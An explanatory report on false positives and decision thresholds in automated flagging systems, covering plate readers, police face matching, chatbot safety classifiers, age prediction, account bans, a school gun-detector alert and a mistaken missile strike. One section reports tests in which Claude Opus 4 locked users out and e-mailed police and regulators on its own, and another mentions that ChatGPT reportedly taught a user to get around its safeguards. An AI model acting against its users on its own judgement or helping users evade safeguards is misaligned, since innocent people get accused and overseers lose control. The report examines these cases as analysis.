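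This count gives each case one cause. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers detained the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. The Institute's summary attributes the case to the camera, but an officer who compared the plates would have seen the error. The sample also contains only cases that reached the press or the courts, so it can't show how often a misread leads to a stop. A later version of the Institute's list, with 37 entries, includes the Roseville case, although police say that no misread led to that stop.

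### Live face matching in Britain

British police use cameras in public places to compare passing faces with a watchlist of wanted people. The best-known early trial was at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where 93% of the alerts were false.

The technology has improved a lot since then. In the year to September 2025, cameras used by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, scanned about 3.15 million faces and raised about 2,100 alerts, 10 of them false, according to the force's annual report. In a separate six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

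Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's railway police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The face matching produced one false match and led directly to no arrests.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 2017 | 170,000 | 2,470 | 2,297 | 1 in 74 | 93% |
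| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3.15 million | about 2,100 | 10 | 1 in 315,000 | 0.5% |
| London rail trial | over 500,000 | not given | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | unknown |

The last two columns answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to walk past the camera needs the rate per face, and an officer about to approach a stranger needs the rate per alert. A simple formula connects them:

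false alerts per alert = false alerts per face × faces scanned per alert

In Cardiff the system scanned about 69 faces for each alert, so an error rate of 1.4% per face became 93% per alert. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 1,500 faces for each alert, so a tiny error rate per face became one false alert in every 200 alerts. The rate per face always looks better than the rate per alert, and the gap is wider when a force scans a crowd that contains hardly anyone it wants.

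The false match rate per face is a poor guide to how useful a system is. The rail trial did slightly better on that measure than the Metropolitan Police, but if its one false match was also its only alert, every alert was wrong. The difference is probably due to who was on the watchlist and who was on the trains.

For its plate readers, Roseville publishes the rate per alert, which is much to its credit because that is the less flattering one.

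### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten is a small sample, but chance is not a very convincing explanation. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, there would be only about a 1 in 80 chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts being for Black people.

The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart, or the watchlist may have contained many Black people. Face-matching software tends to confuse people who look alike, so such a list would produce more false matches among Black passers-by even if the software were equally good with every group. The police decide who goes on the watchlist, so part of the gap would then come from their choices. Separating the two effects would require knowing how many faces were scanned in each group and the make-up of the list.

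A false alert should end when an officer compares the faces, but it doesn't always. SC Media mentions a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites his case in asking the Metropolitan Police to stop face matching until Parliament has legislated.

### What the forces do not count

Nearly all these figures come from the police, including Roseville's zero, which covers only misreads. The 416 "correct matches" are plates the software read correctly, and some of those cars may no longer have been wanted. The zero also leaves out harm from searches. In Volusia County, Florida, a woman spent 13 days in jail after police mistook her car in a Flock image for one at the scene of a fatal accident.

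Austin's auditor also reports no incorrect or unjustified stops, after reading all 286 of the forms that officers fill in when they stop a car on an alert. If the forms are accurate, the true share of wrong stops is probably below about 1%. But the officers wrote the forms themselves, and the auditor and the police used the same forms to count wrong matches, so the count leaves out any misread that an officer noticed and ignored. Austin's misread rate could be as high as Roseville's. The number of scans is also an estimate, because Flock deletes its data after seven days and staff missed some of the deadlines for saving it.

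None of the forces reports how many wanted cars or people went past unnoticed. Techdirt describes at least two cases in Roseville in which suspects drove through the camera network and no camera got a usable picture of their plates. A force could estimate its misses by putting the plates of its own cars on the hot list and driving those cars past the cameras, or by putting volunteers on the face watchlist and having them walk past. Austin entered one plate as a test during its trial, but the auditor gives no result for it.

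## Language-model services that act on safety flags

A company that runs a chatbot usually controls both the flags and the decisions made on them, whereas police forces buy their plate readers and HMRC gets its travel matches from the Home Office. The company trains *classifiers*, smaller AI models that scan messages for signs of misuse or danger, and writes the rule for acting on what they flag. The mildest action is to refuse one request or pass it to a weaker model. The company can also restrict the account, close it or tell the authorities.

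### Refusing a request or switching models

Classifiers check every request to Anthropic's most capable public models, the Claude Fable series. When a classifier flags one about hacking techniques, sensitive biology or certain kinds of AI development, the app normally tells the user and has a less capable Claude model answer instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The check covers everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a flag. A wrong flag can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, which it says helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It charges only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest, but it doesn't give the rates.

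Anthropic published a measurement from live traffic for an earlier set of classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, Claude refused about 19 more (0.38% of the sample) with the classifiers on, an increase too small to be statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the replacement, which refuses about 0.05% of live traffic. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, as the fabric factory's screener did.

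These classifiers look for people seeking help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Since very few users want that, the refusal rates are close to false-positive rates. A PPV also requires the number of real attempts and the share that the classifiers catch. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt and that both systems catch 95% of them. Among 100 million conversations:

| | Earlier classifiers | Replacement |
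|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations refused | 380,000 | 50,000 |
| Real attempts refused | 950 | 950 |
| PPV | 0.25% | 1.9% |

At least 98% of the refusals are wrong under either system, but refusing may still be the right policy. Under the replacement system, refusing does less harm than answering if helping a would-be weapon maker is at least 53 times as bad as turning away a curious student, and hardly anyone would put the ratio below 53.

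The same 50,000 mistakes would do far more harm if the company responded with something stronger than a refusal. A wrongful refusal gives a user a weaker answer or makes them spend a few minutes rephrasing. Age checks would ask 50,000 people for a photograph of their face or an identity document. Police reports would hand over 50,000 people's private conversations and bring officers to some of their homes. Suppose a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful age check 10, a wrongful police report 1,000, and a missed target 10,000. The break-even PPVs are then about 0.01%, 0.1% and 9%, so flags with a PPV of 1.9% would justify a refusal or an age check but not a police report.

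When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and wrong flags, so it can't be used on its own to calculate a false-positive rate or a PPV. It also averages over very different users. Some independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because the safeguards kept triggering, and on one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

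Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier in August to let through everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the new classifier still catches everything the company wants to stop, the original classifier's PPV for biology was at most about 15% by the new standard.

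Anthropic calls the other 85% false positives, but the original classifier worked roughly as the company intended. The company had decided to block nearly the whole subject because misuse could be catastrophic and because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. So these wrong refusals came mostly from a policy choice, even though a better classifier removed them. Anthropic made a similar choice for the later Fable 5.1, widening the safety margin on cybersecurity because the model had become better at it. This is consistent with the break-even formula, which gives a wider margin when a missed target becomes more harmful.

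### Guessing a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that it would estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18. The system uses signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they log in and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI moves flagged accounts to a teen version with stricter filters on topics such as violence and romantic roleplay. An adult can undo this by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the image within seven days.

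The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times took roughly 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that would be 12 million. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teen version and considered the identity check an invasion of privacy. OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is "not perfect" but gives no rate for adults mistaken for minors, so the PPV is unknown.

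It is possible to see how much depends on the missing number. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million are adults and the system catches 88% of the 100 million minors:

| Share of adults flagged as minors | Adults wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 12% | 108 million | 45% |

Minors are common, so about half of even a mediocre detector's flags would be correct, and the action that follows a flag is fairly mild. But each percentage point of error puts nine million adults in the wrong version, and they can only leave it by showing their face or a document.

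The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned to let adults have erotic text chats with ChatGPT, and its own wellbeing advisers unanimously objected, partly because minors would get around the protections. In March OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely, citing other priorities as well as internal concerns and technical problems. The delay reduced the potential harm from each minor the detector misses, without any change to the detector.

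Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, found that test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, if the testers were adults, other signals may have correctly pointed to an adult. But a child who registers with a false birth date may also be hard to spot, and a plain statement of age is about the best evidence the system could get.

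### Signs of a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Of a billion users, that would be 1.5 million and 700,000 people a week. These are the shares of users that an analysis marked as showing the signs, like the reviewers' apparent prevalence in the benefits example, and they don't give a PPV.

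Even a small error rate would greatly change the estimated share of users with suicidal intent. Suppose the method catches 90% of the people with suicidal intent and wrongly marks one in 1,000 of the other users. If it marks 0.15% of all users, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true share of about 0.06%, and two thirds of the marked users would not have the intent. Wrongly marking them does little harm if ChatGPT only offers a helpline number, but much more if the service alerts a parent or calls an ambulance.

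A system can also do too little about a correct flag. After OpenAI launched the teen version, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the Youth AI Safety Institute judged that it should have. The Institute's testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

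The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That would be a fault in the decision rule, though waiting for a pattern spares parents many false alarms. There would also have been no alert if the classifier had missed the messages, and outside testers can't tell which happened. OpenAI could find out by checking whether the classifiers had flagged the testers' messages.

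### Closed accounts and appeals

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 closures (Anthropic, 2026). A year earlier, it had closed 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 closures (Anthropic, 2025).

The 42,000 closures reversed on appeal are 0.4% of the 11.4 million total. That would be the share of wrong closures only if everyone with a good case had appealed. Many people don't appeal, because they open another account, miss the notice or expect to lose. Of the closures that were appealed, 11% were reversed, which would mean about 1.2 million wrong closures if the people who appealed were typical. They probably weren't, because someone who has lost months of work has more reason to appeal than a spammer with thousands of accounts.

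Without assumptions about the people who didn't appeal, we can conclude only that between 42,000 and 11 million closures were wrong, even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly. The PPV is therefore at most 99.6%, which is hardly informative. The company could narrow the range by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of closures that nobody appealed. A few hundred would be enough to estimate whether the error rate is nearer 1% or 10%.

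The share of successful appeals rose from about 3% to 11% in a year. The classifiers may have got worse, reviewers may have become more generous, or the company may have started closing a different kind of account. The company also closes accounts for reasons unrelated to dangerous content, such as because they were created from an unsupported location. The published total doesn't separate these from safety cases, so even a correct error rate for all closures could be a poor guide to the rate for safety flags.

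For reports of child sexual abuse material, Anthropic publishes a more useful breakdown. It made 15,079 reports in the same six months to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. The two methods fail differently. A wrong hash match most likely means that someone put the wrong image on the list, as with a stale plate on a hot list, while a wrong classifier flag means that the software misjudged a picture. The published figures don't include how many reports investigators later confirmed, which is needed to calculate a PPV for each method.

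### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not refer it to the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

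OpenAI had already loosened that threshold by the time of the letter. Several months earlier, it had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on new criteria that let reviewers refer someone who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under those criteria. After the shooting, OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated detection, and better detection of banned users who return.

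The last promise was needed because the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching people who return after a ban, but it missed this account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

The decision failed on the attacker's first account, and detection failed on the second. Only a different decision could have helped with the first account, because the flag had already reached a reviewer. On the second, a better detector would have helped only if the company had then done more than close the account again. A flag might well have led to a police report if the attacker was still using that account after the criteria changed, but the letter doesn't give the dates.

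The harm attributable to the decision also depends on what the police would have done with a report, which nobody knows. The company's statement that it would report the account today doesn't settle whether the reviewers chose badly in 2025. The standard that Guo and colleagues proposed for people who follow AI recommendations would compare the reviewers' decision with the best one available on the information they had. Applying it requires knowing how many other accounts contained similar conversations and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone, and OpenAI's letter gives neither number.

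More of the facts may come out in court. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). An American journalist who obtained some of the conversations reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. If so, part of the failure was in what the chatbot said, before OpenAI made any decision about the account.

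### How readily to call the police

With a looser threshold, a service catches more attackers but also reports more innocent people. Suppose a service's reviewers close 50,000 accounts over violent conversations in one year, and 25 of those users are planning an attack. These numbers and the results of the two rules below are invented.

| Rule | People reported | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Planners missed |
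|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 10 | 490 | 15 |
| Loose | 10,000 | 20 | 9,980 | 5 |

The loose rule finds ten more planners and reports 9,490 more innocent people, or 949 for each extra planner. If the police stop every planner they hear about, the loose rule is better if a missed attack is more than 949 times as bad as a wrongful report. After eight deaths in one town, many people would accept that a missed attack is that much worse. They could add that people who plan violence seldom tell a chatbot the target, the means and the date, so a rule that requires all three will miss most of them. The police can also check things the company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun.

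However, the police will not stop every planner. If they stop one in ten, the attack has to be about 9,500 times as bad as the wrongful report. Wrongful reports can also be serious. Officers may arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or question a novelist about a plot. People who know that a chatbot may report them may stop telling it about violent thoughts, and then nobody, including the chatbot, has a chance to talk them out of violence. Twenty times as many reports would also leave the police less time for each, so they would miss some of the extra planners.

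Most of this disagreement is about the value of p, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous, and OpenAI is better placed than anyone to estimate it. Outsiders could judge the threshold if OpenAI published how many accounts it refers to the police and the police told it how many referrals led to anything. The case for the loose rule is strongest where the police response is mild, such as a call from an officer trained in mental health. OpenAI now has experts look at difficult cases first. This verification step should raise the PPV of the reports without missing many planners, provided the experts see enough of the conversation.

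### Models that report people on their own

In all of these systems a company decides what to do about a flag, but an AI agent with access to e-mail can make that decision itself. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model sometimes did so in tests where it had a command line, was told to act boldly and saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It locked the users out of their systems or e-mailed the press and the police. In one test the staged files showed a drug company planning to falsify clinical trial data, and the model wrote to the US drug regulator.

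The drug company did not exist, so every such report was a wrong flag followed by a drastic action. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information, and it advised against telling the model to act boldly in ethically doubtful situations. An agent typically sees a few files out of thousands, so it may miss the memo that explains a strange payment. Someone who wants to harm a colleague could also plant evidence.

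Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to practically rule this out, because it does not consider the model's judgement good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from AI systems. Claude can still object or refuse to continue the task.

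That policy has the same drawback that Tumbler Ridge showed, because a model that correctly recognises a fraud but only declines to help does not stop it. But caution is the better choice while the models' error rates are unknown. Suppose that agents handle ten million business tasks, that 1,000 of them involve a real crime, and that the agents recognise every one. If they also mistook one innocent task in 1,000 for a crime and reported every suspicion, they would accuse about 10,000 innocent people or firms, and only about one report in eleven would be right. An agent that first took its suspicion to a person inside the company, such as a compliance officer, would prevent many of those false reports, though this safeguard would fail if that person was committing the crime.

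## Investigations of single incidents

Much of what the public knows about flagging systems comes from single incidents, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting. An investigator can follow one flag from stage to stage and ask at each whether the harm would have happened if that stage had gone right, which can't be done from a table of totals. Investigators sometimes find a cause this way that nobody had thought to count.

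A case report can't give rates because investigators pick cases that ended badly. In the benefits example, phone calls would prevent 1,584 of the 1,980 wrongful suspensions. In each of the other 396 files, an investigator would find that a caller had checked the claim and got it wrong. Twenty such files would make the calls look useless, because the people the calls protected would have nothing to complain about and investigators would not see their files.

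### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a ride home from football practice. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, checks the school's camera feeds for objects resembling guns, and it flagged something in Allen's hand.

An Omnilert alert passes two human checks before it is supposed to reach the police. The company's own monitoring staff look at the image and forward it if it seems real, and the school district's safety office then confirms or cancels it. Principals and other staff also get the notifications, but only to keep them informed. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

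| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

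Allen recalled "like eight cop cars" and officers pointing guns, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. He and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The police have defended their response.

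Maryland's inspector general for education reported on the case in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner soon after the incident that Omnilert's reviewer had then passed the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held".

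The inspector general also found out why the cancellation had no effect. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image, which on a phone makes it easy to miss the text that cancels the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

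### Testing each stage

With the sequence laid out, it is possible to ask what each repair would have done on its own.

| Repair | Would armed police have stopped the students? |
|---|---|
| The software does not flag the object. | No |
| Omnilert's reviewer rejects the image. | No |
| The principal sees the cancellation. | Almost certainly not |
| The school's police officer asks the safety office before calling the precinct. | Probably not |
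| The precinct learns that safety staff have cancelled the alert. | Probably not |

The false alert and the four later failures were each necessary for the harm, so preventing any one of them would have prevented it. The but-for test therefore can't rank the five causes. If they shared the harm equally, the detector's side would account for one fifth of it, or two fifths if the company's reviewer counts as part of the flag rather than as the first check on it.

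The district's knowledge at the time is a better guide. By 7:06 its safety office had looked at the picture and decided there was no threat. The report that reached the precinct 11 minutes later was an old copy of a flag the system had already corrected. A reference policy with the district's information would have sent nobody, so nearly all of the harm came from the decision stage, even though a better detector would also have prevented it.

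This does not make the principal reckless, because a principal who sees what looks like a gun and no cancellation has a reason to call someone. Under district rules, administrators should work with the central office, and the principal tried to reach the safety staff. But the inspector general could not confirm that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance logs.

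The notification design made this kind of mistake likely. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each had an independent 1% chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the alert, about 14% of cancelled alerts (1 − 0.99¹⁵) would still set off a response. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. The plaintiffs' lawyers also want cancellations to be logged automatically in the police dispatch system and dispatchers to verify an alert's status before sending anyone.

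Omnilert and the district both maintained that the technology had worked as intended. That is a fair description of the detector, which is meant to flag too much and leave people to sort the flags. It is a less fair description of the whole product, which includes the screen on which a principal can overlook a cancellation. A vendor can therefore be responsible for part of the decision stage.

### What Kenwood leaves open

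The students' complaint cites the inspector general for its claim that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. Matthews (2026) points out in *What is Omnilalert?* that the finding was that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the schools required a call to the police. Some of the others involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't all mistakes. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of what the software first flagged, so of 10,000 initial flags, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would need the police.

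The district didn't have to choose between sending armed officers to every forwarded alert and ignoring them all, because its safety staff could sort the alerts in about two minutes. If those had been the only options, and fewer than 1% of the alerts needed the police, sending officers to every one would have made sense only if ignoring a real threat were at least 99 times as harmful as an armed response to a false one. Many parents would say that it is.

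None of these figures shows how many guns the system misses. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but did not detect the attacker's handgun before the shooting began. No court has ruled on that claim. Someone who read only about Kenwood would want a higher alert threshold than someone who read only about Antioch. Setting the threshold requires the rates of both false alerts and missed guns, which neither case provides.

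Allen is Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. This reasoning is weak, since a detector that ignores race could still misidentify objects more often in dark-skinned hands. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts the finding and also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. His first doubt is about the software, and his second is about the principal's decision. Testing the first would require false-alert rates by group, and testing the second would require a record of which cancelled alerts staff passed on anyway.

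### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said the missile killed 150 students, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which carries CNN's reporting. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 people killed, most of them children.

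The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which US forces were attacking. Two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post's sources also pointed to an intelligence error, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran on 11 March. On these accounts, the missile hit the location its planners had chosen, and the error was in the intelligence they used.

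Later reporting also pointed to a failure in the decision to strike. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN in July that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. "Bypassed" could mean that officials read the warnings and went ahead, which would be a bad decision by particular people, or that nobody had to check the warnings before approving a target, which would be a bad procedure.

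Official findings have been slow to appear. An Associated Press reconstruction, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, noted on 2 July that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators had been interviewing service members since the spring. On 19 September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed its account to officials involved in the inquiry. Press TV is Iranian state media, so the quoted phrase deserves less weight than a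 published report would.

If the accounts of old data and bypassed warnings are right, the Minab strike resembles the benefits example. A correct record would have prevented it, and a fresh check probably would have too. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions, so the stale record also counts as a failure in the decision. That seems right for an armed force that maintains its own records and knows how old they are, but a pilot or missile crew that received only the coordinates is in a different position.

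### Did automation share the blame?

Speculation about the role of artificial intelligence began early. The Washington Post interviewed people familiar with its use in the Iran operations. An expert identified as Dr Jones told TRT World that intelligence had failed disastrously, but left open whether AI had driven the mistake or only assisted the people who made it. Reporters' sources later attributed the mistake to old data and missing checks.

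The case for blaming automation doesn't need the software to have made the error. It holds that software which produces targets faster than people can examine them leaves less time for each, so more bad records get through. The reply is that the record was wrong whatever software used it. An invented example shows what each side is claiming:

| | People choose the targets | Software speeds up the choice |
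|---|---|---|
| Targets struck | 100 | 1,000 |
| Records that are out of date | 2% | 2% |
| Stale records that the check misses | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong strikes | 0.4 | 12 |

The records are equally bad with and without the software, and perfect records would eliminate wrong strikes in both cases. But there are 30 times as many wrong strikes with the software, a factor of ten from the extra targets and a factor of three from the weaker check. Someone who looked only at the records would miss that increase. Automation increases the harm here through the decision policy, which lets identification errors through.

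An error like Minab's can happen without modern AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, having mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three people. The databases that planners used to check the target still had the embassy at its old address, so the check didn't catch the mistake. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort", and that it had suffered because staff were stretched. The bombing doesn't show whether AI made the Minab error more likely in 2026.

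The question would be much easier to answer if we knew whether software put the school's site on the target list or moved it up the list, and how long a person spent reviewing the site before approving the strike. If CNN's sources are right about the repeated warnings, it is somewhat less likely that nobody had time to notice the problem, but the list may still have been too long for anyone to re-verify.

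### Counting over many strikes

One strike can't show how often civilians die because an armed force mistook them, or their building, for a target. In 2021 Azmat Khan of the New York Times reported on 1,311 of the US military's own assessments of possible civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State, and visited more than 100 of the places involved. Four years earlier, Khan and Anand Gopal had surveyed air strikes on the ground in northern Iraq. Their figures differ a great deal:

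| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US military | Cases involving misidentification | 4% |
| Khan, at the sites visited | Incidents in which misidentification was a major factor | 17% |
| Khan, at the sites visited | Deaths and injuries in those incidents | Nearly a third |
| Khan and Gopal | Strikes killing civilians with no discernible Islamic State target nearby | About half |

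The military's reviewers relied mostly on its own footage and logs, the same material that had misled the people who ordered the strikes, and rarely visited the sites. Reporters who visit the sites have an independent source, but they can reach only some places, and a survivor may not know that a fighter was in the house next door. Finding no target months later doesn't prove there was none at the time of the strike.

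The share of harm attributed to misidentification also depends on whether incidents or casualties are counted. At the sites Khan visited, an incident involving misidentification caused more than twice as many casualties, on average, as one without it. A single large strike can also change the result. Suppose 100 strikes killed five civilians each, and misidentification caused ten of the strikes. Adding one strike that killed 175 people by misidentification would raise misidentification's share of the strikes from 10% to 11%, and its share of the deaths from 10% to 33%.

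Even a perfect count of this kind would not separate harm caused by identification errors from harm caused by policy. Minab would be recorded as a misidentification, although a fresh check might have prevented it. If a family was killed beside a real target, the count would not include their deaths as misidentification, even though the planners may have struck only because they failed to see that anyone lived there.

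### Hindsight and the newest component

An investigator who already knows that the object was a bag of Doritos will find it hard to see a gun in the picture. This is less of a problem at Kenwood, because three people rejected the image within two minutes, before anyone knew the outcome. Their judgement is better evidence than any later opinion that a reviewer could tell the object was not a gun.

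The published accounts of Minab include no such second reading, so an investigator has to reconstruct what a careful planner would have done without knowing the result. Most old records may still have been accurate. But if only one in 200 now pointed at a school or something like it, with 150 people inside, there would still be an average of 0.75 deaths for every old record that nobody rechecked. Rechecking a record would take an analyst perhaps a few hours. Checking was therefore justified even without hindsight, provided that planners knew the data were old.

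People also tend to blame the newest part of a system. This is partly reasonable, because a harm that appears soon after a change may well come from it, and without Omnilert nobody would have sent an alert about Allen's hand. But a headline about software that mistook a snack for a gun draws attention to the detector, even though the district had already corrected the detector's mistake. An investigator who examines only the software will blame the software, just as Sharma's agent-only method attributed every lost message to the agent.

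Blaming a strike on "outdated data" can be just as convenient as the opposite explanation, because it makes the strike sound like an error that nobody made. But someone decided how old a record could be before a person had to check it again.

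## How to run an audit that assigns error by stage

An investigator works backwards from one harm, but an auditor who wants rates has to start from everyone the system screened, including the people it never flagged. The auditor also has to settle several questions before seeing any results. The example here is again the benefits agency, with its 100,000 claims, 2,880 flags and 21,800 units of harm.

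### Fix the population and the harm

The population is every case the system screened in a set period. "Case" needs a definition, because one car can raise dozens of alerts, as in Los Angeles, and the rates depend on whether the auditor counts cars or alerts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of its content that breaks its rules. Pinterest counts views instead of posts, since one post may reach many people and another nobody. For the benefits agency, the natural unit is a claimant.

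The auditor then lists the events that count as harm and gives each one a weight. Safety researchers often skip this step. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. People will dispute any set of weights, so the auditor should record the reasons for them and repeat the final calculation with other plausible weights. An audit that compares two periods must also count the same kinds of case in both. HMRC's comparison of its first rollout with the relaunch did not do this.

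### Log every stage

| Stage | What to log | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The entry used, its source, and when someone last confirmed it | Tell a stale entry from a misreading |
| Flag | Score, threshold, software version, time | Work out what another threshold would have flagged |
| Check | Who checked, against which source, with what result | Tell a skipped check from one that failed |
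| Action | What the operator did, and when it began and ended | Measure how long a wrongful action lasted |
| Outcome | The finding, and whether it rests on evidence or on silence | Separate confirmed targets from people who never replied |

The system should leave a field blank if nobody fills it in. The software in Los Angeles patrol cars entered "no action taken" in blank fields, so nobody can now tell whether that entry records a decision or an omission. The operator also has to keep enough data on unflagged cases for an auditor to sample them, and keep it until the outcomes are final. HMRC was still revising its findings nine months after it stopped opening cases in the first rollout.

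### How many cases to check

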